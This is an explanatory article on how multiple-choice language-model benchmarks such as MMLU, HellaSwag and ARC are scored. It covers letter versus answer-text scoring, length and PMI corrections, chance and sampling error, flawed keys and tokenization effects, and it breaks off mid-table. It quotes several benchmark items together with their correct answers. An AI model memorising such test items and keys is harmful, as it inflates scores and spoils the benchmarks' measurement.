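# How multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC are scored, and how scoring choices change measured accuracy

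## What the benchmarks contain and what an accuracy score means

A multiple-choice benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions, each with a few possible answers, and an answer key that records the correct ones. Researchers run a model on every question and report its accuracy, which is the share of its choices that match the key. MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag are three of the most widely used benchmarks. MMLU covers school, university and professional subjects, ARC covers grade-school science, and each HellaSwag item is a short passage with several possible endings.

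A language model outputs probabilities over pieces of text, and whoever runs the test has to decide how to turn those into a choice. Evaluators do this in several ways, and switching from one to another can raise or lower the same model's score by many points. A figure such as "80% on MMLU" does not by itself show which method was used.

### Where the questions come from

ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, is the oldest of the three. It is unrelated to ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) gathered 7,787 science questions that examiners had written for pupils aged roughly 8 to 13, then ran two simple programs on all of them. One program searched a large web corpus for a sentence that matched the question together with an option. The other measured how often words from the question appeared near words from the option.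 Questions that both programs got wrong became ARC-Challenge, and the rest became ARC-Easy.

The question "Which property of air does a barometer measure?" is easy because many web pages mention barometers and air pressure in the same sentence. ARC-Challenge includes the question "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?", to which the answer is luster. The other options are mass, weight and hardness, and the word-counting program got this question wrong because text about minerals often mentions hardness. The test portions hold 2,376 Easy and 1,172 Challenge questions. On the Challenge portion, none of the systems that Clark and colleagues tried did significantly better than guessing.

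Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, wanted questions that were trivial for people but hard for models. They took passages from video captions and from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles, and used each passage's real continuation as the correct ending. A language model generated the wrong endings. The researchers trained a classifier on part of the data to tell real endings from generated ones, ran it on the rest, replaced the wrong endings it easily detected with new ones, and repeated the process. Crowd workers then removed wrong endings that seemed realistic. People scored 95.6% on the resulting benchmark, and the best model at the time, BERT-Large, scored 47.3%.

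One item comes from the copy of the data on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. In it, a man sits down by a sink and another man starts washing his hair. The correct ending is that he "scrubs in the shampoo and then washes it off". In the three wrong endings, he drops the faucet into the sink, wanders over shaking his own wet hair, or turns on the water and gets out of the chair. The answers to the official test set are secret, so researchers commonly report results on the 10,042 validation questions (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*).

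MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) came a year later. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) to measure what a model learns from its training text. Its 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reproduces a typical item, about how glucose enters a muscle cell. The correct option is "via protein transporters called GLUT4", and the wrong ones name insulin, hexokinase and another family of transporters.

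The original MMLU paper lists 14,079 test questions, and the version now in use has 14,042. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) classifies about 78% of the current questions as outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model's overall score is therefore weighted towards subjects that mostly require recall. In 2020 the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, while its smaller versions scored at chance level. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8%, based partly on real exam results and partly on what they call an educated guess.

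### How a model produces an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Given a prompt, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software can pick one of these tokens, add it to the prompt and run the model again, and by repeating this it gets a written response. It can also skip the writing. In that case it feeds in a text that already exists and reads off how probable each token was, given everything before it. The probability of the whole text is the product of those numbers:

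P(t₁ … tₙ | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Software adds up logarithms instead of multiplying, and the sum is the text's log-probability.

A base model is trained only to continue text, so it may well follow an exam question with another exam question. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on requests and suitable replies. A reasoning model is trained further, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out its working before giving an answer. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and test them to track progress.

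A base model doesn't reliably answer questions, so evaluators usually put a few solved ones in the prompt before the real one. These few-shot examples don't change the model's weights, but they show the expected answer format. MMLU provides five per subject. GPT-3 scored 43.9% with them and about 37.7% without them.

### Three ways to score one question

Under letter scoring, the prompt for the mineral question contains the question, four lines from "A. luster" to "D. hardness", and the word "Answer:". The software compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. It ignores all other tokens. Hendrycks and colleagues scored MMLU this way, and papers also call the method MCF or symbol format. In an example from Hugging Face, the model's most probable next token is the word "Zygote", but the model still earns the point if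 the right letter is more probable than the other three.

Answer-text scoring leaves the options out of the prompt. The software appends each option ("luster", "mass", "weight" and "hardness") to the question in turn, computes the option's log-probability, and picks the option with the highest value, often after correcting for length. This method is also called CF, cloze or RC. It suits HellaSwag, where each option is a continuation of the passage.

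In generate-and-extract scoring, the model writes a response and an extractor (a simple rule or a second model) looks for the chosen option in it. EvalScope, an evaluation harness (software that builds prompts, runs models and computes scores), has a HellaSwag prompt for this method. The prompt lists the endings under letters and tells the model to reply with only "ANSWER:" and one letter.

The numbers below are invented, but a single model could produce all of them.

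| Method | What the software gets from the model | Choice | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring | A 0.20, B 0.05, C 0.04, D 0.11; the other 0.60 goes to tokens such as "The" | A, luster | yes |
| Answer-text scoring | Log-probabilities: luster −7.2, mass −6.0, weight −5.8, hardness −4.1 | hardness | no |
| Generate-and-extract | "The answer is luster." | none, if the extractor accepts only letters | no |

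Exact match gives credit only when the model's answer, after any stated clean-up, is identical to the answer key. It hardly matters in letter scoring and answer-text scoring, because the choice always comes from a closed list and the software compares one option's label with another's. It matters in generate-and-extract scoring, where the model writes its answer freely. If the key is "A", then "A" matches, "(A)" matches if the clean-up strips brackets, and the option's text, such as "luster", fails unless the scoring code handles it.

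### Chance

Someone picking blindly among four options will be right 25% of the time. A few ARC questions have three or five options, and Clark and colleagues put blind guessing on the Challenge set at 25.02%. To take guessing out of a score, researchers use the chance-corrected score:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k) × 0.25. Solving for k gives the formula. An accuracy of 80% becomes 73%. The correction is larger at lower accuracies. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) starts from a base model that scores 37% on MMLU, which corrects to 16%.

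Correcting for chance also helps when comparing tests with different numbers of options. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) lists the base model Gemma-4-E2B at 57.7% on MMLU and 24.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options. The MMLU-Pro score is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, but guessing on MMLU-Pro would yield only 10%, so the corrected score is about 16%.

The 25% floor applies only when the scoring procedure always returns an option. In generate-and-extract scoring, an unreadable response scores zero, so a capable model can land below 25%. Models also rarely guess at random. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the passages from HellaSwag and left only the endings, Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, still chose correctly about 47% of the time, compared with 62% with the passages. OLMo 2 32B scored about 65% without the passages and 87% with them. Much of a model's HellaSwag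 score above 25% therefore need not come from understanding the passage.

### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that its makers might have asked, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. If each question is an independent draw that the model gets right with probability p, the standard error of its accuracy over n questions is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

At 80% accuracy this works out as follows.

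| Test | Questions | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 1.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 0.8 |
| HellaSwag (validation) | 10,042 | 0.4 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.3 |

A 95% interval is about two standard errors either way, or roughly 77.7% to 82.3% on ARC-Challenge and 79.3% to 80.7% on MMLU.

These standard errors are probably too small. Paquin and Jain argue that MMLU questions within a subject share topic, source and authors, so the 14,042 questions carry less independent information than their number suggests. When a model writes out its answers and the software picks tokens at random, the model can also answer the same question differently on a second run, which adds more noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out how to report such uncertainty. *evalci* (2026) builds on that work with a software library, and warns that standard errors that account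 for repeated sampling of the same question can be more than three times as large as the simple ones.

The standard error formula accounts for chance in which questions ended up on the test. It assumes a fixed rule for what counts as a correct answer, so it doesn't account for the choice of scoring method. *Arkios* (2026) reports four accuracies for a small English–Nepali model on the same 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions. With no examples in the prompt, the model scores 34.1%, or 36.6% after a length correction. With ten examples, it scores 38.4%, or 41.6% after the correction. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, while the gap between the lowest and highest is 7.5 points. A larger test would shrink the standard error but not the gap. The gap can be wider on MMLU, where Hugging Face found that one model scored 63.6% with one piece of software and 48.8% with another.

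### Wrong keys and flawed questions

Mistakes in the test do not average out. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each subject, 5,700 in total. They estimate from this sample that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error. Errors included unclear questions, garbled options, wrong answer keys, and questions with no correct option or more than one. Virology had the highest error rate, at 57% of the sampled questions. Ten leading models of the time scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, and between 86% and 93% on those without errors.

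Chizhov and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the whole HellaSwag validation set, and checked a subsample against human judgments. By the model's labels, 1.1% of items have the wrong ending marked as best, 8.0% have more than one correct ending, and 85.1% have utterly implausible wrong endings, which make the question easier. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to audit 12 benchmarks against a 19-rule rubric from education. Every HellaSwag item broke several rules, so Chizhov and colleagues' counts of specific flaws are more useful for separating bad items from tolerable ones. Across the 12 benchmarks, writing errors tended to lower accuracy, while questions that appear word for word online tended to raise it.

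### Where the tests stand in 2026

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. They compared the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with its standard error on 60 benchmarks, and found high or very high saturation in 29.

MMLU is nearly saturated for the strongest systems. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, looked at four frontier models in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and found no reported MMLU score for any of them. Missing scores don't prove saturation, since developers leave results out for many reasons. But the Indian model Sarvam-105B, which is well behind the frontier on harder tests, has a reported score of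 90.6%. Based on the error estimate of Gema and colleagues, a model that got every sound question right and every flawed one wrong would score about 93.5%, only about three points higher.

*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports scores of 70.9% on MMLU, 53.5% on ARC-Challenge and 73.7% on HellaSwag for its base model, alongside results for four competitors. On ARC-Challenge, the five models score between 51.2% and 54.9%. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference between two of them is about 2.1 points, so even the best and worst models are hard to tell apart without comparing their answers question by question. The comparison is limited by the small number of questions in the test, since all five scores are far below the ceiling.

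Researchers also use these benchmarks to track training experiments. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses all three, scores base and instruction-tuned models with different settings, and warns against mixing them up. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* measures ARC-Challenge every 1,000 training updates and MMLU every 2,000. For ARC-Challenge, the model generates at most eight tokens and must begin with the correct label, while for MMLU, the software compares the probabilities of the options. If the two accuracy curves diverge, the cause could be the subject matter or the scoring.

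## Scoring by the probability of each answer's text

Answer-text scoring rates each option by its probability as a continuation of a prompt that doesn't list the options. The method is easiest to understand when the prompt is a passage with a missing ending.

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in the style of HellaSwag. A man has put bread in a toaster and pushed down the lever, and the prompt ends with "Moments later, he". Two possible endings are "takes out the toasted bread." and "starts driving." The software attaches the first ending to the prompt and reads the probability of each token in the ending. Suppose the five words and the full stop are one token each, with probabilities 0.10, 0.50, 0.60, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.90. Their product is about 0.0038, and the ending's score is the natural logarithm of that product, −5.6. If the three tokens of "starts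 driving." have probabilities 0.02, 0.15 and 0.60, its score is −6.3, so the first ending scores higher before any correction for length. The software leaves out the probabilities of the prompt's tokens because they are the same for every option.

For exam questions, the prompt is usually "Question:", the question, and "Answer:", followed by the text of one option. Any few-shot examples show a question and the text of its correct answer, also without the other options.

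The method became common with GPT-3, which was introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) and scored this way on multiple-choice tasks. According to *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), the method was used because a list of lettered options followed by a single letter is unnatural text for a model trained only to predict the next token, and GPT-3 did much better when it could complete the question with an answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to a 2018 paper by Trinh and Le. The method is still used for base models. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense benchmark in more than 100 languages, applies it to models without instruction tuning and has instruction-tuned models write out an answer.

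On HellaSwag, the prompt can be the passage alone, without "Question:" or "Answer:". GPT-3 scored 78.9% with no examples in the prompt and 79.3% with several. The examples added little, presumably because the model had no unfamiliar format to learn. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models and found that answer-text scoring worked better than letter scoring on HellaSwag and two similar benchmarks, while letter scoring worked better on ARC and MMLU.

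### Correcting for length

Every extra token multiplies an option's probability by a number below one, so long options tend to score lower than short ones whatever they say. Evaluators use four scores, one uncorrected and three that try to remove this bias or a related one. With q for the question and a for the option, they are:

- No correction: log P(a | q)
- Per token: log P(a | q) / number of tokens in a
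- Per character or byte: log P(a | q) / number of characters or bytes in a
- Pointwise mutual information (PMI): log P(a | q) − log P(a | "Answer:")

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) scoring subtracts an option's log-probability after a generic prompt such as "Answer:" from its log-probability after the question. The difference measures how much the question raised the option's probability.

The four scores can disagree about a single question. In this invented item, option 1 is correct.

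| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability after the question | −9 | −6 | −7 | |
| Tokens | 6 | 3 | 5 | |
| Characters | 30 | 18 | 20 | |
| Log-probability after "Answer:" only | −14 | −8 | −10 | |
| **No correction** | −9 | −6 | −7 | option 2 |
| **Per token** | −1.50 | −2.00 | −1.40 | option 3 |
| **Per character** | −0.300 | −0.333 | −0.350 | option 1 |
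| **PMI** | +5 | +2 | +3 | option 1 |

Option 2 scores highest without a correction because it is short. Option 3 scores highest per token because its 20 characters are split into five tokens. This can happen when the tokenizer cuts a rare word into several pieces. Once the model has seen the first piece, the rest are often easy to predict, which raises the average. Dividing by characters removes that advantage. Option 1 also scores highest under PMI, because the question raised its log-probability by 5, more than it raised either of the others.

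Character and byte counts are almost the same for plain English text but not for many other scripts, which matters for comparisons across languages. The correct answer's per-byte score, with the sign reversed and the logarithm in base 2, is also its bits per byte, a measure used to follow pretraining. Scoring also needs a rule for the space before each option, which Gu and colleagues include in the character count.

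Dividing by length can also overcorrect. It assumes that every token or character lowers an option's log-probability by the same amount, but the later words of a long option are often predictable from the earlier ones ("bread" after "toasted"), so a long option's average can be too high. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that length correction frequently creates a bias towards longer answers. The paper's alternative, Bayesian accuracy, computes the posterior probability of each option under an explicit prior over answer lengths. It needs no extra runs of the model and showed less length bias than either uncorrected or length-corrected accuracy across the benchmarks tested.

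Benchmark designers can reduce the problem before scoring. *Global PIQA* dropped questions whose two options differed in length by more than 25 bytes, adjusted for language, wherever this still left 100 questions in that language.

### Competition between wordings

Length is only one reason a correct option can have a low probability. A model spreads its probability over every possible text, including different ways of saying the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) uses a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", and a wrong one is "puddle". A model may well give a high probability to answers that mean a bath, but it will put most of that probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option. "Whirlpool bath" can then have a lower probability than "puddle".

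The same thing happened when Holtzman and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the most populous country in North America. GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada", but it ranked "Canada" higher when they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A."

PMI is meant to cancel this effect. "U.S. of A." is improbable after almost any prompt, so its log-probability after "Answer:" is also very low, and subtracting that value removes much of the penalty for the rare wording. Holtzman and colleagues compared scoring rules on 16 test sets with eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. At every size, PMI scored best or tied for best on more than 60% of the sets. They did not test per-character correction.

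To check that competition between wordings explained the gain, the researchers used COPA, a test of cause and effect. One item has the prompt "The bar closed because" and the options "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 wrongly preferred the first. They then reversed each item, so that the model scored "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". This removed the competition because the scored text was the same for both options. Reversing the items also made the scores less sensitive to phrasing. In the original format, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20, whereas in the reversed format both versions gave about −12.

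Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason uncorrected scoring is less accurate than PMI. Their accuracy figures support this only weakly. If competition were lowering uncorrected accuracy, reversing the items should have raised it, but accuracy rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three. The largest GPT-3 fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while PMI on the original items reached 89.2%. The researchers suggest the original phrasing was more natural, which may be true, but it leaves the cause of PMI's gain uncertain.

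Wiegreffe and colleagues found a way to put an upper limit on the effect of competition between wordings. They add up the probabilities of all the listed options, and the remainder is the most that other wordings could hold. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 remains, so the choice would not change even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle". Listing the options in the prompt moved probability onto them. For instruction-tuned models with two solved examples, competition could then have affected at most 5% of predictions on any of three datasets. However, listing the options did not always improve accuracy, and for some base models accuracy fell sharply.

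In the same experiments, PMI raised accuracy when the prompt left out the options, as prompts do in answer-text scoring. It generally lowered accuracy for models that did better with the options in the prompt. PMI is also biased against answers that would fit many different questions, because ranking options by PMI is equivalent to ranking them by how probable each option makes the question.

### Which correction works on which benchmark

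Gu and colleagues compared the four scores on ten benchmarks as part of OLMES, a proposed standard for evaluating language models. They tested 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and put five solved examples in each prompt. The table shows how many models got their highest accuracy from each score, which score OLMES adopted, and how many points lower the average accuracy was with that score than with each model's best score.

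| Benchmark | None | Per token | Per character | PMI | OLMES choice | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | PMI | 0.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 1 | 1 | 13 | 0 | per character | 0.1 |
| HellaSwag | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | per character | 0.0 |
| MMLU | 0 | 0 | 7 | 8 | per character | 0.4 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | PMI | 0.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | PMI | 0.6 |
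| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 | per character | 0.2 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 0 | 1 | 13 | 1 | per character | 0.1 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 7 | 0 | 7 | 1 | none | 1.1 |

The tenth benchmark, WinoGrande, scores the same continuation after different prompts, so all four scores make the same choice.

The wrong correction can greatly lower measured accuracy. Average HellaSwag accuracy was 57.5% with no correction, 61.2% with PMI, 73.0% per token and 74.5% per character. On OpenBookQA, PMI raised the average from 33.0% to 54.1%. MMLU averages varied much less, from 39.5% to 42.2%. PMI gave the best MMLU score for one more model than per-character correction did, but it requires extra computation, and OLMES uses it only where there is a strong reason to.

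PMI had the highest average on ARC-Challenge (49.0%) but the lowest on ARC-Easy (70.0%, compared with 78.7% for per-character scoring), even though both sets come from the same collection of exam questions. Holtzman and colleagues plausibly suggest that many correct answers to the Easy questions, which simple word-matching programs could solve, are stock phrases that are probable in any context, and PMI subtracts that advantage.

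Something similar seems to happen on HellaSwag. Its machine-written wrong endings are often odd, so an ending's probability without the passage is a clue to whether it is correct. When Holtzman and colleagues had the largest GPT-3 choose an ending without the passage, it was right 43.5% of the time. Per-character correction keeps this clue, which PMI discards, so its higher score partly reflects the flaw that Chizhov and colleagues found when they removed the passages. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean that per-character correction measures understanding better.

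In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of OLMES, saying that its settings were chosen by convention and by the accuracy they yield. They prefer to judge a setup by whether scores rise steadily during training, are clearly above chance and rank models consistently. In one comparison, two setups ranked six small Norwegian models in largely opposite orders, but the setups differed in several ways besides the correction, so the reversal can't be attributed to the correction alone. Across their experiments, answer-text scoring was the better choice for smaller models, and letter scoring became more competitive as models grew.

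The small average losses in the table make a fixed correction for each benchmark look safe, but Gu and colleagues measured them on the same 15 models they used to choose the corrections. Some individual losses were also much larger, such as the 4.3 points Llama 3 8B lost on CommonsenseQA. The best correction also seems to depend on how strong the model is. Per-character correction was best on MMLU for all five of the strongest models and best or joint best on ARC-Challenge for four of them, while most of the weaker models did better with PMI.

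BoolQ shows why accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a scoring method. Its answers are "yes" and "no", usually one token each, so there is no length bias to remove. Dividing by the number of characters still raised accuracy for seven models, because "yes" has one more letter than "no" and the division favors the longer answer. Gu and colleagues called this an accident and left the scores uncorrected, which lowered accuracy by an average of 1.1 points.

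### acc and acc_norm

Many published results come from the Language Model Evaluation Harness, software maintained by the research group EleutherAI. It reports two accuracies for multiple-choice tasks. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains that "acc" uses uncorrected log-probabilities and "acc_norm" divides them by each option's length in bytes. Both come from the same run of the model, but PMI needs another run to score each option without the question.

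EleutherAI leaves out per-token correction because it depends on the tokenizer. Two models could assign the same probability to every text and still get different scores if they split the text into different tokens. Gu and colleagues are not persuaded, since the correction is only used to rank options within one model. That is true, but the two models in EleutherAI's example could still choose different options and so have different accuracies.

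Confusing acc with acc_norm can hide a large difference between models. In the OLMES results on HellaSwag, OLMo-1B scored 65.2% and Mistral 7B scored 83.0% with per-character correction, but Mistral 7B scored only 64.5% without it. Letter scoring avoids this problem because every answer is one letter long.

Published results also show differences of this kind. Gu and colleagues collected ARC-Challenge scores for Falcon-7B from several papers, including 42.4% from the Llama 2 paper and 47.5% from the OLMo paper. Both papers used answer-text scoring with no examples in the prompt, but the Llama 2 paper normalized by character count and the OLMo paper used PMI. Their prompts may also have differed in other ways.

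### Questions that need their options

No correction can help when the question makes sense only alongside its options. If an option is "none of the above", the model scores it without seeing the other options, so its log-probability mostly reflects how often the phrase follows questions of that kind. Holtzman and colleagues point out that "all of the above" has the same problem. PMI doesn't solve it because it still scores each option separately.

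Some questions that begin "Which of the following" can be answered without seeing the options. Gu and colleagues quote one about which material makes up most of the Earth's core, which a model can answer with "iron". Others, such as "Which of the following numbers is the largest?", can't be answered without the list. The mineral question from ARC-Challenge falls in between. Luster can be seen just by looking at a mineral, but so can color, which isn't one of the options. A model that puts most of its probability on "color" has given a good answer, but its score depends on how it ranks the four options, to which it gave less probability.

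These limits lower strong models' scores. Gu and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B scored only 69.0% on ARC-Challenge with answer-text scoring, far below its score with letters. A hybrid method lists the options in the prompt without letters and still scores their full text. The model can then compare the options, and their length matters less because once the first few tokens identify an option, the rest is almost certain. Gu and colleagues note that the hybrid method's scores usually fall between those of the other two methods.

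Rules can choose the scoring method from a question's wording, for example by using letter scoring for "which of the following" questions and answer-text scoring for unfinished sentences. Lee and colleagues tried hand-written rules of this kind and found that they often lowered accuracy.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that many companies' interfaces to their commercial models do not return the log-probabilities this method requires, so outside evaluators have to use the models' written answers instead.

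## Scoring by the probability of the answer letter

Letter scoring takes the model's answer to be whichever of A, B, C and D is the most probable next token after a prompt that lists the options. In the invented figures for the mineral question, the four letters together had a probability of only 0.40, and a written reply might well have begun with "The". The model still earned the point because A only had to be more probable than B, C and D. Dividing A's probability of 0.20 by the total of 0.40 gives 50%, which evaluators can treat as the model's confidence in its answer.

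A model can give the answer letters a low total probability without having low accuracy. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* that OLMo 7B Instruct gave the chosen letter nearly all the probability when the prompt included three solved examples. Without examples, the chosen letter's probability was no longer far above that of other tokens, but accuracy was similar.

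Letter scoring also needs only one run of the model per question, while answer-text scoring needs one run per option, or two with PMI. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) compared the two methods on 20 datasets, where answer-text scoring needed 4.3 times as many runs as letter scoring.

### The space before the letter

Most tokenizers have separate tokens for a letter alone and for the same letter with a space before it. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423, so the software has to look up the one that fits the end of the prompt. If the prompt stops at the colon, the next token in ordinary text is " D". If the prompt ends with a space after the colon, that space is already a token and the next one is "D".

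Published evaluations differ on whether the space before the answer letter belongs to the prompt or to the letter's token. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two on MMLU with 15 models and no solved examples, and every model scored higher, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, when the space was in the letter's token. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with the space in the prompt, but Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6% with the space in the letter's token. On HellaSwag, the same Qwen model gained more than 11 points.

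The likely reason is that tokenizers normally join the space to the letter, so a separate space followed by a bare letter is an unusual sequence for the model. Llama 3.1 8B's results with numbered options fit this explanation. Its tokenizer splits " 1" into a space and a "1", so both prompts produce the same tokens, and the model scored 62.2% with each.

The letters in the option list can also differ from the answer token, because an "A" at the start of a line is usually the token without a space. Gu and colleagues put a space before each letter in the list so that the tokens match. This may not raise accuracy. In *Mind the Gap*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.3% with a space in the option list and 63.9% with the ordinary list.

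The choice of token also affects how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Expected calibration error measures this by grouping answers into bins by confidence, then averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. For Gemma 3 4B, tokenizing the space together with the letter cut this error from 7.4 to 1.7 points.

### Tying a letter to its option

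Letter scoring, unlike answer-text scoring, requires the model to link its chosen option to the corresponding letter. Robinson and colleagues call this skill multiple choice symbol binding. In their example, they gave GPT-3 the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and its most probable letter was A, for pizza. When they reversed the list, the most probable letter was still A, which now stood for French beans.

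To measure how well a model binds answer options to their letters, researchers ask each question with its options in every possible order and compute the share of orders that produce the most common answer. Four options have 24 orders, so a model that picks the same option in 18 of them scores 75% on that question. A model that always answers A scores 25%, because each option sits under A in six of the orders. The score doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a model can bind letters well and still know little about the subject.

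On 100 questions from OpenBookQA, the most consistent models were Codex and the largest InstructGPT model tested. OpenAI made both by training GPT-3 further, Codex on computer code and InstructGPT on following instructions. GPT-3 itself was about half as consistent, and GPT-2 and a smaller InstructGPT model had a consistency close to 25%.

The next table shows each method's accuracy on three datasets. The first figure in each cell is the highest accuracy among three ways of scoring the answer text (uncorrected, per token and PMI), and the second is the accuracy with letter scoring.

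| Dataset | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 57.4 / 41.4 | 58.4 / 77.4 | 65.6 / 83.0 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 76.4 / 70.8 | 82.4 / 97.6 | 84.0 / 97.4 |
| RACE-m (reading comprehension) | 57.2 / 50.2 | 66.8 / 89.6 | 67.0 / 89.2 |

On OpenBookQA, Codex leads GPT-3 by 8 points when scored by answer text and by 42 when scored by letter. According to Robinson and colleagues, Codex's further training consisted entirely of Python files, which are an unlikely source of school science. Most of the 42 points therefore probably reflect better binding of answers to their letters, and someone who saw only the letter scores would greatly overestimate how much more science Codex knew.

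With several solved examples in the prompt, Codex scored higher with letters than with answer text on 16 of the 20 datasets, and its average gain over all 20 was 9.7 points, even though answer-text scoring used whichever correction worked best on each test set. The largest gain, 44 points, came on Cosmos QA, whose options contain irregular spaces. These make a correct option less probable as text but don't affect its letter. Robinson and colleagues confirmed this by randomly changing the capitalization of the options on three datasets. Average accuracy fell by 12.4 points with answer text and 1.3 with letters.

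### How models find the letter

A letter score near 25% can mean that the model doesn't know the subject or that it can't match letters to options. Wiegreffe and colleagues built a test to distinguish the two. The prompt says that corn is yellow, asks what color corn is, and lists four colors under letters. Every model they tested always wrote the correct color when the prompt didn't ask for a letter, so a wrong letter means the model failed to match letters to options. Many models also got perfect or nearly perfect scores with letters but did much worse on MMLU and HellaSwag, so their errors on those benchmarks come mainly from the questions rather than from matching letters. Base models learn to match letters to options partway through pretraining, so an early checkpoint can fail the color test.

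The researchers also traced which parts of the model produce the answer letter. They ran a question twice, first with the correct option under A and then with it under B, and copied the model's internal state at the last token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In OLMo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying layer 24 switched the answer from A to B. Most of this effect came from a single attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) had already described similar heads in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B. These "correct letter heads" attend to the label of the correct option, using both the letter and its position in the list.

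When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave the options the unfamiliar labels Q, Z, R and X, the middle-to-late layers of the OLMo and Qwen models first favored A, B, C and D, even though those letters weren't in the prompt. The models switched to the correct labels only in later layers.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, asked whether a model picks an option before it finds the matching letter. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the answer from the internal states of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3 8B on ARC-Easy. Just after the last option, a probe could predict which one the model would choose. When the researchers reassigned the letters without moving the options, the probe could still predict the chosen option's place in the list, but no longer its letter. The letter became predictable only near the point where the model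 answers.

This suggests that the models choose an answer first and then match it to a letter, but the evidence from interventions is weaker. When Wong and colleagues altered the early signal, the output letter hardly changed. The same kind of change at the last token before the answer had a large effect. The early signal may therefore be a by-product of the decision rather than its cause. The result also comes from only two fairly small models.

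If labeling is a separate step, a model could choose correctly and still output the wrong letter. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) offers some support for this, having found attention heads in models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that often picked out the correct option more reliably than the model's final output did. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) found that improving the labeling step through training reduced bias towards particular option positions.

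### Letters compared with answer text

Lee and colleagues ran both methods on 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. The table gives the average accuracies with no solved examples in the prompt, starting with the benchmark where scoring by letter helped most.

| Benchmark | Answer text | Letter | Gain from letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 41.5 | 77.8 | +36.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 39.7 | 69.4 | +29.7 |
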